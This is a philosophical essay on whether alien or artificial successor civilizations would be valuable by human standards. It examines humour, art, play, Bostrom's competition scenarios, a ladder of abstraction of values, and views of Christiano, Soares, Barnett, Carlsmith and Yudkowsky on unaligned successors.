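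*Inside “Inside Jokes”* (Greengross and Mankoff, 2012) breaks the theory into five conditions. A belief must be active in someone's picture of the situation, it must have got there covertly, she must take it to be true, it must turn out to be false, and finding this out must not upset her much. A film gag described in the Washington Examiner's *Hee Hee=MC2* illustrates these conditions. The camera cuts between a woman out walking and a banana peel in her path. She steps over the peel and falls down an open manhole. Viewers had assumed, without noticing, that she would be fine if she missed the peel. If someone states this assumption aloud beforehand, the belief is no longer covert and the joke fails. If the woman were real and badly injured, most people would be too upset to laugh.

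According to the book, the basic case of humour is catching your own mistake, such as hunting for sunglasses that are on top of your head, so a solitary mind could have humour. Greengross and Mankoff object that such moments are hardly ever very funny, which is odd if mirth evolved for them. They also point out that the errors corrected in jokes are usually trivial or fictional, while people correct dangerous ones without laughing.

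A theory that makes humour useful for thinking does not imply that all intelligent minds would have it. In Amir's *In Memoriam* (2025), Dennett calls emotion "the control system of cognition", because how someone feels determines what she thinks about next. Any mind that makes hasty guesses will need some way of deciding when to check them, but it need not enjoy the checking. A computer can run a consistency check every second because its program includes the instruction. As with sympathy, humans evolved a feeling that solves a general problem, and other kinds of mind could solve it without one.

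### Whether an alien could get the joke

An alien species that gets a burst of pleasure whenever one of its members exposes a false assumption might still find nothing funny, because humans have pleasures of this kind that are not humour. Suppose a bat costs a dollar more than a ball, and together they cost $1.10. Most people quickly decide that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The answer exposes an unnoticed and harmless mistake, as the theory requires, yet nobody laughs. Someone who finally sees that the crossword clue "Pop star" leads to "nova" may enjoy it a great deal, but Greengross and Mankoff call this an "aha" experience rather than a "ha-ha" one.

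The theory also fails to explain some things that people find amusing. They laugh at episodes of *Seinfeld* that they know by heart, and saying "nice weather" in the rain is mildly funny though it fools nobody. When the psychologist Robert Provine recorded what students laughed at in conversation, most of it was as ordinary as "I'll see you guys later." Greengross and Mankoff think laughter may have originated in social play. Young chimpanzees make an open-mouthed face while they chase and wrestle, which signals to their partners that the attack isn't real. If humour grew out of such play, it would be more likely in minds that enjoy each other's company than in minds that merely make mistakes. The Huffington Post's *Time to Put Humor Under the Microscope* mentions a rival, the benign violation theory, in which something is funny when it seems both wrong and harmless. On that view, to find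 things funny, successors would need some sense of what is threatening or improper.

Dennett thinks humans are the only animals with a sense of humour. Hietalahti (2021), in *Laughing with machines*, is less sure. He cites evidence of laughter in rats and dolphins, and reports that Koko, a gorilla who learned sign language, laughed at her own jokes. He notes that people credit a gorilla with humour only if they can see what is funny about it. The same bias would affect a human visitor to an alien civilization. The blogger Peter (2012), reviewing the book *Inside Jokes*, likes its theory that humour is a reward for spotting false beliefs, but finds it somewhat arbitrary which false beliefs count as funny. If so, aliens with a similar reward might find different ones funny. The android Data in *Star Trek* can define a joke but never gets one, and a human might be in the same position with alien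 jokes.

A human observer could still notice whether the aliens were amused together and whether they ever laughed at themselves. Hietalahti considers laughing at oneself the highest form of humour. He thinks it requires a view of the world, an awareness of one's place in it and a willingness to criticize oneself. These seem worth having in a successor even if no human could follow its jokes, and an agent that only checked its own records for errors would lack them.

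Humour does not seem to be an essential good. Dennett calls its absence "a severe disability", but he is thinking of a person surrounded by others who joke. No one would be left out in a civilization where nobody joked. Earnest beings who loved each other and made discoveries would lack something most humans want, but few people would call their civilization worthless.

### Why there is art

Darwin noticed that many kinds of animal have a taste for beauty, and wondered how it was related to human art. He explained this taste by sexual selection, in which females choose the more beautiful males. *Another Darwinian Aesthetics II* describes how Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, disagreed, holding that beauty could only be a sign of health and fertility. According to Zaidel (2019), in *The Evolution of Aesthetics and Beauty*, the biologist Amotz Zahavi took up the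 link between art and mate choice in the 1970s, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller later developed it in detail.

Miller (2001), in *Aesthetic fitness*, argues that artistic skill evolved like the ornaments of other species, as an advertisement of good health, a good brain and good genes. The theory of costly signals explains why anyone should believe the advertisement. Suppose that admiration for a song is worth b to the singer, and that the song costs a skilled singer c₁ and an unskilled one c₂. Only the skilled will sing if

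c₁ < b < c₂.

If singing brings a benefit (b) of 30 and a burden of 10 for a skilled singer (c₁) but 50 for an unskilled one (c₂), the skilled singer gains 20 and the unskilled one would lose 20, so the song is reliable evidence of skill. Miller's *Precis of 'The mating mind'* extends the theory to language, creativity and morality, with both sexes displaying these traits and choosing mates by them.

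There is some evidence that humour evolved through mate choice. Greengross and Mankoff cite research in which funnier people had more sexual partners. This explanation is more doubtful for art in general, and Traditions of Conflict's *Sexual Selection Through Mate Choice Does Not Explain the Evolution of Art* rejects it. The essay begins with Darwin's remark that women's choices depend largely on men's social position and wealth. Courtship also doesn't explain why parents sing to babies.

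If Miller is right, minds that don't mate lack the original reason for making art. They might still have allies or customers to impress, but a mind with no rivals would gain nothing by showing its superiority.

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls music "auditory cheesecake", meaning that it pleases people by stimulating abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech. On this view music is a by-product rather than an adaptation for attracting mates or competing with rivals. Other minds might have by-products of their own. A species that navigated by echoes, for example, could have an art of echoes that humans could not hear. But these by-products would depend on quirks of design that an engineer or a ruthless competitor might regard as waste.

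Other theorists think art helped our ancestors survive in more direct ways. Singing and dancing may have bound groups together, stories may have preserved useful knowledge, and imagining things may have been good practice for solving problems. Chakrabarti lists several of these benefits and doubts that they would apply to superintelligences. Such minds would probably have no long childhood in which to learn from stories, and could pass on knowledge by copying it. They might also want to communicate exactly, while much of the pleasure people take in art depends on ambiguity. This argument is weaker for a society of many limited minds that have to earn each other's trust.

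The accounts can all be partly true, since love songs and lullabies may have different origins. None of them shows that successors would lack art, because what first caused a taste need not be what sustains it. Chakrabarti suggests that a superintelligence might simulate its human ancestors out of interest, make beautiful things for aliens it hopes to meet, or simply enjoy creating. Schmidhuber's formula for curiosity would also give successors a motive to make art, if it is right about art. Nobody yet has a good way to estimate how likely these possibilities are.

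Chakrabarti thinks art is one thing that would make a universe of pure industry valuable. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that art is essential, since love and discovery could do the same. Some people get no pleasure from music and still have good lives. But they live among people who enjoy it, and a galaxy without any art would be a much larger loss than one person's indifference to music.

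### When nothing needs doing

Greengross and Mankoff describe play among young primates and children as a safe way to practise physical and social skills. A mind that could copy a skill from another mind would not need the practice. One that had to learn for itself might practise at length in simulated contests, as some chess programs do by playing against themselves. But it would stop once the contests no longer improved it, whereas human adults often keep playing games they will never get better at.

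The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that play would be the main activity in a perfect society. The hero of his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) comes from Aesop's fable, in which the grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole most quickly by carrying it there, but she accepts a rule against this and hits it with a club from hundreds of yards away, because the rule makes golf possible.

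The Grasshopper then imagines a utopia where machines supply every good on request, all scientific questions have answers and nobody has any psychological troubles. Someone who enjoys carpentry can still build a house there, but since he could have the house without the work, he is choosing a less efficient way of getting it for the sake of the activity. By Suits's definition, he is playing a game. So is a scientist who refuses to look up the solution to a problem, like someone who won't look at the answers to a crossword. The Grasshopper concludes that playing games is the only thing left to do, and so must be what makes utopia worth wanting.

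Suits knew this was a strange result. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who can't bear thinking their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that the houses they build are really needed and that the old scientific problems are still unsolved, and utopia comes to an end. Some people would feel the same way about successors who did nothing but play.

Suits also seems to leave out some valuable activities. Two friends talking on a beach are not trying to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, and neither is someone listening to a symphony. He has the Grasshopper argue that utopia would have no art because art is about striving, hope and suffering, which its inhabitants would no longer know. But people who have never been to war still read the *Iliad*. His broader argument still shows why play is a useful test of a civilization. Once all their goals are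 secure, agents that value every activity only as a means will either stop acting or guard those goals forever, and only agents that enjoy some activities for their own sake will have anything else to do.

### When work drives out play

Suits's utopia assumes that nobody is competing for anything, whereas Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers what happens if competition never stops. Bostrom rejects the belief that evolution tends to produce ever more valuable forms of life. It may have done so for a while, but the traits that help a mind reproduce can change, and the new ones may not include anything people care about.

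In one of two scenarios Bostrom describes, "the mindless outsourcers", people have become software and can buy mental abilities as services. They have little reason to be able to do arithmetic, or to put their thoughts into words, if a specialist module does it better and more cheaply. Eventually modules manage people's goals for them as well. Those who prefer to keep all their faculties are less efficient and are outcompeted, until the economy consists of modules trading with each other and there may be nobody left whose welfare matters. Bostrom later compared this society to a Disneyland with no children.

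The other scenario, "all work and no fun", is possible even if everyone stays conscious. Bostrom thinks much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying things like humour, love, games and art for their own sake. These tastes once helped people to reproduce. In a future economy, the fittest workers might be those who do nothing but dull, repetitive work at high intensity, and the tastes would then gradually disappear.

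Even a small disadvantage in growth can reduce a group's share of resources to almost nothing if it lasts. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources. The workers' resources grow at 3 per cent a year, and those of the hobbyists, who stop to play, grow at 2 per cent. The ratio of the hobbyists' resources to the workers' shrinks as e^(−0.01t), so after 1,000 years the hobbyists have about one part in 22,000 of the total, even though their own resources have grown almost 500 million times. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between losing one's share and dying out. But growth on that scale has to end, and once every resource has an owner, a group that keeps losing its share also loses what it has. Hobbyists would then need secure property, or some other protection, to survive.

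Bostrom is not confident that showing off would preserve any of the arts, even though agents will always want to show what they can do, and song and humour are impressive because they are hard. Lenders already trust audited accounts more than expensive watches, and future agents may be able to let an auditor test them in simulations or read their source code. If proving your skill by singing takes 10 units of resources and an audit takes 2, and both convince people equally well, singing wastes 8. Display survives only where the audience wants to know about something that can't be verified with fewer resources, or where no one trusts the auditors. Even then, the display need not be art, since burning half your wealth in public would show that you were rich.

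Each of the four goods has a cheaper substitute for at least part of what it did for human ancestors.

| Good | What it may have done for our ancestors | A cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Love and sympathy | secured help from relatives and allies | enforceable contracts |
| Humour | caught hidden mistakes | routine error checks |
| Art | advertised skill, spread knowledge | audits, copied data |
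| Play | trained skills safely | copied skills |

A civilization could have everything in the right-hand column and be extremely capable, yet lack nearly everything humans want from the left-hand column. People would not give up friendship for a better way to get help, because they do not value it as an easy way to get help.

Competition has this effect only if it is intense enough for small disadvantages to matter, it lasts a long time, and those who love art cannot postpone it. An artist who could work as hard as anyone until the competition was over, and then return to painting, would lose only time. Bostrom thinks that in some circumstances the only remedy would be global coordination by a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could change incentives, for example by taxing agents that only work and supporting those that also play. But a singleton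 with the wrong values could abolish play much faster than competition could.

### Social and playful minds elsewhere

A more hopeful reply is that friendship and play might arise through convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently evolve similar solutions to the same problem, as has happened several times with eyes and wings. Any intelligent species that raises its young and lives in groups will have relatives worth helping and allies who return favours. Yudkowsky himself allows that a significant fraction of evolved aliens might have sympathy, since mirror neurons evolved once and could well do so again.

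The evidence from animals supports this to some extent. Laughter in rats, dolphins and gorillas may count as only one case, because all three are mammals and may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Octopuses are better evidence. In aquariums they have repeatedly used jets of water to push a floating bottle around the tank, apparently for fun. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses are also mostly solitary, which suggests that play can evolve without much social life.

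All this makes love and play more likely in evolved aliens, though aliens that have them might still do terrible things. It is much weaker evidence about artificial minds, which need not have had parents, rivals or a childhood. Those that learn from humans may acquire human tastes by imitation, but that is no more certain. Convergence also does not resolve Bostrom's worry that these goods will disappear when something more efficient does the same work. He grants that natural selection produced them once, but octopuses have never had to compete with rivals designed to outperform them.

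## Particular goods or a structure that alien minds could fill differently

An audit can prove a worker's skill as well as a song can, but people who want successors to have art would not accept audits in its place. They might accept the practice of a species that has nothing a human would call art, but whose members meet in silence once a year and come away seeing their lives differently, as some people do after reading a great novel. On the content reading, this civilization lacks something humans value. On the structural reading, it may lack nothing, because the meetings provide what makes art valuable.

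### A ladder of abstraction

People can describe what they value in more or less detail. A woman who loves Bach's cello suites might hope that the far future contains those suites. She might also be content with some music, or at least something that moves its audience as music moves her. If she were less demanding still, she would ask only for beings who learn, choose, care and grow, or only for agents who get what they want. These descriptions form a ladder, each leaving out more than the one before. The table starts from the bottom rung and uses art as the example.

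| Rung | What successors must have | Who passes | Who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human particulars | Bach, Shakespeare | software copies of human minds | Alexander's robots, whose art no human could follow |
| Kinds | some art | Alexander's robots | the species with the silent meetings |
| Functions | something that does for them what art does for humans | the species with the silent meetings | a species that only studies and raises its young |
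| Forms of life | learning, choosing, caring, growing | a species that only studies and raises its young | aliens who replay one game level forever |
| Goal-attainment | agents that get what they want | the paperclip maximizer | an empty universe |

A civilization that passes one rung also passes every rung above it, as long as its members enjoy their art as humans do. Higher rungs therefore admit more successors, but with less assurance about what those successors are like.

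The same idea has a more exact form. Let φ(w) be the description of a world w at some rung, and let u(w) be its worth by human standards. To choose that rung as the right one is to claim that

if φ(w) = φ(w′), then u(w) = u(w′).

Someone who thinks a successor civilization needs only the same kinds of goods as ours, such as music, believes nothing would be lost if an equally rich alien tradition replaced all human music. If only goal-attainment matters, paperclips could replace the music without loss too, provided that somebody wanted them just as much.

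### Too strict at the bottom, too lenient at the top

The bottom rung excludes every alien, and it would probably exclude our own descendants too. A reader of Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* wonders what Mozart would have made of Skrillex's loud electronic dance music. Mozart might have loved it, heard only noise, or recognized a fellow musician without understanding the music. None of the writers on succession discussed so far asks that the future contain only human particulars.

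The top rung has the opposite problem. A paperclip maximizer that fills the universe with paperclips would score highly because it gets exactly what it wants. Easy goals would also raise the score, so a thermostat that "wanted" only a temperature of 20 degrees, and reached it, would do as well as a civilization of philosophers who achieved everything they hoped for.

Requiring a successor to preserve the functions of human goods is ambiguous, because "function" has two meanings. The function of art might be whatever effect caused it to evolve, in which case Miller's theory implies that audits can replace it. The structural reading is plausible only if the function is whatever makes art worth having to those who have it, which people are not very good at identifying. A reader who replied to an essay by Christiano gave a hopeful example. A caveman who saw modern life would notice that nobody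 hunts, sits at a campfire or lives in a cave, and would conclude that people are starving, lonely and homeless. In fact houses are better shelter than caves. The example works well for shelter because everyone can say what shelter is for, but it works less well for the campfire. Central heating replaces the warmth but not the evening spent around the fire, and the caveman might have trouble explaining why that mattered to him.

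Forms of life, as a standard, are also too vague to exclude a paperclip maximizer, which learns physics, chooses between plans, cares about paperclips and grows more powerful. To exclude it, we have to require that successors learn partly for the sake of learning and care about somebody, not just something. These additions are close to Yudkowsky's boredom and sympathy, so his short list is roughly this standard with the gaps filled in.

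The best support for the structural reading comes from filling in the details of a strange goal. The reader of Carlsmith's essay who wondered about Mozart imagines paperclippers who make every paperclip different, each one standing for a moment or an idea in its owner's life. The paperclips are still useless, but they resemble mementos, and the civilization seems much more worth having. The reader also expects that real alien goals would nearly always have this sort of complexity. That is too optimistic, since an agent can stop exploring once it is no longer useful. But the example shows that people's dislike of the original maximizer has little to do with paperclips themselves.

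### What makes another kind of life go well

Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) defends the thesis that the same theory of well-being is true of every being that has any well-being. If only pleasure makes a human life go well, for example, then only pleasure makes a bat's or a robot's life go well. The thesis is compatible with the differences between creatures that lead many people to doubt it, because a single theory doesn't imply that the same activities benefit everyone. Hedonism can be true of a dog and its owner although they enjoy different things, and a theory that counts knowledge as one of several goods can be true of a mouse that never acquires much.

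If Lin is right, anyone who says that music is good for humans and clicking is good for aliens must explain both with a more general description of what is good. That is a reason to describe goods more abstractly, but invariabilism leaves open how abstract the description should be. The one true theory could include friendship, in which case aliens without friends would have worse lives than ours even if they never missed having any.

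Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) bases the good life on human nature. He thinks people live well by developing the properties essential to humans as living things, especially their ability to form sophisticated beliefs and act on sophisticated intentions. He measures sophistication partly by form. By that measure, knowing a law of physics is better than knowing how many blades of grass are on a lawn, because the law covers more cases and explains more of what else one knows. A project that takes years and organizes many smaller aims counts for more than a whim.

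Aliens could do very well by this measure with no human goods at all, but so could a paperclip maximizer. It would have superb physics, and one plan would organize everything it did for billions of years. Hurka's theory concerns human nature, so he is not committed to admiring the maximizer. But anyone who applies his measure to successors would need to add a condition on what their projects are for, or at least require that someone be conscious of the knowledge.

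Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, who both follow Aristotle, tie flourishing to a form of life, the characteristic way a kind of creature lives. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot describes a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. The wolf is defective because wolves live by hunting together, while a tiger that hunts alone has no such defect. Thompson points out that even simple biological descriptions depend on the form of life. When an amoeba divides, it is reproducing, but when one of your skin cells divides, you are only growing or healing.

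The Aristotelian view fits the structural reading well, since very different processes can play the same part in different lives. It is harder to apply to artificial minds, which may have no settled way of life. A society of AIs could redesign itself every year, and if it chose to replay one video game level forever, any member who grew restless would count as defective. The view also gives each kind its own standard without ranking the kinds, so a tapeworm can flourish as a tapeworm even though few people would want a galaxy of tapeworms.

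### Judging successors by their origin

In 2018 Christiano asked which AIs humans should be happy to give the universe to, even if those AIs did not have human aims. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what humans want. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with the obedient AI is worth 1, the successor has to be worth at least 0.9. This is a demanding standard, although some of his reasons for handing over control concern fairness between civilizations rather than what the successor would do.

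He thinks that people who trust AIs with the future picture them as children who will spread through the universe making their own strange version of art. He finds it just as accurate to picture them as companies. An automated PepsiCo could also spread through the universe, pursuing its own strange version of profit. The comparison is useful because "their own version of" can go in front of anything. The phrase means only that the successors' activity corresponds to something in human life, which may not be something anyone values for its own sake.

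Christiano's own candidate is deliberately impractical. Humans would simulate evolution on an Earth, restarting it until it produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. These beings would run on fast computers, so they would soon overtake us. They would also be safer from ecological disaster and would not think much more slowly than any AI they built. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own home and receive another from a civilization that had simulated its members. He thinks this exchange would leave everyone better off than accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

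A selfish civilization could take the home it was offered and also keep its old one. Christiano would therefore test the simulated people first and give control only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilization in ten passed, the procedure would need about ten attempts. One of his readers added that the civilization must also be selective about whom it trusts, because giving control to somebody who would pass it to anyone is no better than giving it to a random stranger.

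This approach relies on the successor having come from the same sort of process as humans did, so it doesn't require a list of the goods a successor needs. Christiano doubts that much depends on the details, such as whether the simulated planets are 10 per cent smaller than real ones. But similar origins can produce very different tastes, and a species that was generous to outsiders could still treat its own members terribly. Christiano's rough guess was that being content with a flourishing but unaligned successor could recover 25 per cent of the value that humans would expect to lose by building one, though he said that more thought could reduce this to zero or raise it above 90. He would much prefer an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking about which successors they want.

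Another reader thought that a good successor would share humans' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. His test was whether he could imagine wanting what the successor wants if he changed only inessential facts about himself. It is easy to imagine enjoying an art of echoes if one had a bat's ears, but wanting only paperclips would require much larger changes. The test sounds right, but its result depends on which facts are essential, and the reader admitted that he had no good answer. Choosing them amounts to deciding how specific the shared values must be. If a person's sense of humour is inessential, humourless aliens may pass, and if only having goals is essential, the paperclip maximizer passes too.

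### How much an alien future would be worth

In his 2022 essay, Nate Soares imagines a randomly chosen alien species whose idealized values determine what happens to all the matter within humanity's reach. His best guess is that this would be much better than an empty universe, and that very bad cases, such as conscious aliens who are cruel and see nothing wrong with it, are fairly rare. But he expects a large drop in value between each of these futures and the next: one guided by humans' idealized values, one in which ordinary humans never build superintelligence, one guided by the average alien species, and one guided by a misaligned AI.

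For the case where humans never build superintelligent AI, he gives a 20 per cent chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe, 50 per cent that evolved aliens take it, and 30 per cent that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. His collaborator Rob Bensinger rounded the resulting odds to 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 : ~0.

| Outcome | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia: at least 95 per cent of the possible value | 1 | 3% |
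| Weak utopia: less than that, but lives over 100 times as good as today's | 5 | 15% |
| Pretty good: lives 1 to 100 times as good as today's | 7 | 21% |
| Mediocre, with conscious beings | 5 | 15% |
| Mediocre, without conscious beings | 14 | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1 | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | ~0 | ~0% |

The first three outcomes together have a probability of about 39 per cent. Humans control only 20 per cent of futures, so at least 19 percentage points must come from futures they do not control. Soares expects very little from misaligned AI, so nearly all of this must come from evolved aliens. His numbers therefore imply that about two in five alien-controlled futures would be at least "pretty good". He calls the estimates rough and unstable, but they are surprisingly high for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that value is fragile.

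Soares thinks evolved aliens are more likely than trained AIs to share some human values, because the process that shaped them is more like the one that shaped humans. This overlap makes both good and bad outcomes more likely. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no particular reason to create suffering, but aliens who care about what others feel might want some of them to feel pain.

Soares would also welcome aliens for their company. He imagines ant-like people who would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and who trade with humans only because a treaty backed by force stops them. Humans respond by making affectionate cartoons about them. Soares thinks such a meeting could make the future better even though humans would have fewer stars. But if humans had three times as many stars as the ants, he would not give away a third of them to make the shares equal. He values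 fairness, but he expects the human stars to contain so much more of value that the loss would outweigh the gain in fairness.

It is hard to tell whether the drop from human to alien futures should be so large. Soares calls his ranking a vague intuition and says most of his present ideas about the future will probably seem quaint one day. If humans on reflection would be delighted by things they can't yet imagine, some of those things may already exist among aliens. Soares answers that a future must meet many separate requirements to satisfy "cosmopolitan value", his term for concern for all sentient beings, not only humans, and that an alien species is unlikely to meet them all. In his example, the ant-people are about to wipe out a weaker species called the Fuzzies. A human who cares about all sentient beings cares about the Fuzzies, even if the ant-people do not.

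### Whether satisfied AIs would do as well

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about unaligned AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he judges them by total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome contains the most welfare, whoever has it. A person's wish for a luxury watch does not seem to him much worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip, because either of them may feel satisfied when the wish comes true, and the satisfaction is what counts. On this view, a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who loved their work could be very good.

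Barnett considers two reasons to think that aligned AIs would produce more welfare than unaligned ones. They might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create conscious beings. He doubts the first because consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and because both kinds of AI would learn from much the same human data. He doubts the second because very few humans are total utilitarians. People mostly create conscious animals to eat them, and they like to preserve wild places even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy AIs. So he considers it roughly neutral from a utilitarian standpoint whether AIs share human preferences, though he thinks it clearly matters for people alive now.

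In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where most value would come from. Greenblatt expects nearly all of it to come from agents who deliberately try to create good lives, because a given amount of computation can hold far more value if somebody designs it for that purpose. For example, if 1 per cent of resources had a value of 1,000 per unit and the rest had a value of 1, that 1 per cent would supply about 91 per cent of the total. Even two agents who wanted to create good experiences might differ a hundredfold in how much they achieved by each other's standards. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own values than AIs would.

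He does not need most people to be altruistic. If 10 per cent of people wanted to create good lives and 90 per cent wanted status, the status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The altruists could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. This is plausible if people compete for status as they do now, but they might also compete over who has the most computing power.

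Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone creates it selfishly, so an AI that makes itself extremely happy produces as much welfare as one that makes somebody else equally happy. He also saw no argument that humans would be more altruistic than AIs.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered a toy model of why they might be more reliable. There are a million possible sets of values built from human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including Shah's. A future that gives equal weight to each of humanity's values gives his a weight of 1/1,000. Now let an unaligned AI hold S sets of values drawn at random from the million. The chance that Shah's are among them is S/1,000,000, and they would then have a weight of 1/S, so their expected weight is

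(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000.

Humans do a thousand times better, but only because the AI draws its values at random. If the AI had an even chance of keeping each human value at its original weight, humans would do only twice as well. The model shows why a person should expect to lose something when values change, but not how much training on human data would reduce the loss.

Barnett's best reply was that ordinary generations also replace one another. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 or 1,000 years ago, so future humans might also abandon it. Shah accepted that he would worry about descendants who valued only war and slavery, but he worried less about human descendants because they would share more of his background.

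Most people are not total utilitarians, so even if Barnett is right, his conclusion does not settle what is good by human standards. He has in effect chosen the top rung and added consciousness. This excludes an unconscious paperclip maximizer, but someone who thinks hedonium lacks something important will probably think the same of a galaxy of contented paperclip makers.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

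The top rung may still be right for a different purpose. Carlsmith imagines a liberal society with an unusual minority, the humans-who-like-paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their gardens. Other people in the town collect stamps or listen to noise music. It seems clear that the neighbours should leave the paperclip collectors alone, because the collectors want the paperclips and are harming nobody, whether or not paperclips are valuable.

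Carlsmith thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it. He does not think their wishes are all that matters, partly because some agents want to torture others. But he would help peaceful aliens with strange goals if he could do so with little sacrifice, and he certainly wouldn't take over their planet to put their resources to better use.

He then imagines the paperclip collectors becoming the most powerful group on Earth by fair means. They work harder and organize better than anyone else, everyone gets richer, and nobody loses any rights. Other people keep estates that are enormous by today's standards, but nearly all the galaxies end up as paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from killing everyone and taking their things. So he accepts that bare preferences matter for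 how to treat others, but rejects that satisfying them is enough to make a future good.

This helps explain why the structural reading appeals to tolerant people. They rightly think it would be arrogant to interfere with an alien way of life just because it has no music, but they may wrongly infer that the lack of music makes no difference to its value. We can respect a way of life, as we respect a neighbour's hobby, and still hope that not everyone adopts it.

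Carlsmith also doubts that norms such as respect for property and democratic lawmaking are enough to produce a good future. A society could follow such norms while competition removed all love, joy and consciousness from it, as in Bostrom's scenarios. To prevent this, he thinks, some agents who care about these things must have enough power to preserve them, a premise Yudkowsky calls "no free lunch."

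### Aliens who eat their young

If the right standard lies somewhere in the middle, it most obviously belongs at the level of forms of life. Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, comes close to this view. He uses "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. In 2025 he hosted a symposium in San Francisco on what would qualify. He emphasizes consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he means roughly a power to keep developing new abilities and new forms. A mind with both traits would not spend eternity replaying one game level. But it would not have to care about anybody, whereas Yudkowsky's list of sympathy, boredom and consciousness includes that requirement.

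Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) provides a hard test for his list. In it, a human crew meets a crystalline species and names them the Babyeaters. The Babyeaters have feelings, make art, and are loyal to each other as adults. They also have far more offspring than can survive, and eat most of them after the young have become conscious and can suffer. They consider this the model of moral behaviour and are dismayed that humans do not do it.

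The Babyeaters meet the standard on every rung except the bottom one. They are conscious and curious, make recognizable art, and learn, choose, care and grow. They also have sympathy, at least for other adults. On the Aristotelian view, an adult that spared its young would be defective, like Foot's lazy wolf. Yet hardly anyone would call their civilization a good outcome. If 99 out of every 100 young were eaten, nearly every conscious being it produced would have a short life and a painful death, so an empty universe might well be better.

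A defender of the list could say that the Babyeaters' sympathy is too narrow to count, because real sympathy would extend to their children. This is reasonable, but it adds a requirement that the word "sympathy" did not contain. It would also disqualify many human societies that have combined great art and close friendships with slavery. The more natural explanation is that the list of goods is complete, but the Babyeaters' world also contains suffering, which has to be subtracted separately and which no rung of the ladder measures.

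Carlsmith notices that Yudkowsky made his aliens cruel when he could have made them peaceful paperclip makers. The crew decide to use force because of the suffering, and they look for ways to rescue the young while preserving the rest of the Babyeaters' culture. This suggests that the crew, and perhaps most readers, would be happy for the culture to exist if it hurt no one.

The story's third species makes the issue harder, because it is easier to accept a substitute for an alien's way of life than for one's own. The Super Happy People feel no pain and want to remove it everywhere. They propose that the Babyeaters eat only young that are not yet conscious, which would keep the custom and stop the cruelty. They also intend to change humans so that nobody feels pain, grief or embarrassment again. Humans would still have love and art in some form, but many of the characters are horrified.

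### Whether the two readings conflict

In many cases, the two readings differ only in how much detail they use to describe human values. Both favour Alexander's robots over paperclips, and neither requires the robots to play Bach. But they give different answers about the species with the silent meetings. If the meetings already give its members everything that art gives humans, adding art would still improve the civilization on one reading but would be pointless on the other.

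A variant of the mixed formula used earlier for consciousness shows how large the disagreement is. Let F be how fully a civilization has the right form of life, which we can take to include consciousness, and let G be how far it has recognizable human goods such as music and jokes. Both run from 0 to 1. Leaving suffering aside, its value is

V = F × (b + (1 − b)G).

The number b is the worth of a civilization that has the right form of life but no recognizable human goods. A strict structural reader sets b at 1, so G makes no difference, while a strict content reader sets it at 0, so aliens with none of the human goods are worth nothing. Most people probably fall in between. The paperclip maximizer scores 0 for any value of b because its F is 0.

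Soares and more relaxed writers agree that interesting, caring aliens would be better than nothing and that human art need not survive unchanged, but they may disagree about b. If Soares thinks that such aliens would realize only a hundredth of the value that humans could, his b is about 0.01. Someone who would be nearly as happy with them as with human descendants has a b of perhaps 0.9. This is a disagreement about values, and explaining the ladder to both people would not resolve it. Some of the gap may still be factual, because Soares also expects many aliens to lack consciousness, which lowers F.

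A gamble of the kind that Moorhouse and MacAskill use can give a rough estimate of someone's b. If she prefers a certain future of caring, curious aliens with no recognizable human goods to a 10 per cent chance of a future that has everything, with extinction otherwise, her b is above 0.1. One can ask the same about a single good. Many people would accept a civilization without humour rather than take even a small risk of extinction, provided that its members were curious and fond of each other, but far fewer would accept one where nobody cared about anyone, even if it had humour. So a person can apply the content reading to love, insisting on something quite like the human kind, and the structural reading to humour or art.

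It may also be unclear whether an alien civilization has the right form of life. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would have difficulty giving sensible instructions to a superintelligent AI, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Similarly, ants in charge of humans could ask for sugar and undisturbed nests, but they could not say whether humans should build a hospital or a concert hall. A human who asks whether a vast alien mind "cares" about its neighbours, or only does something faintly similar, might be using a concept that fits that mind no better than an ant's concepts fit a hospital. In that case F would have no definite value, and people would have to decide how far to extend their concept of caring before they could judge the civilization.

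## Whose standards count as human standards

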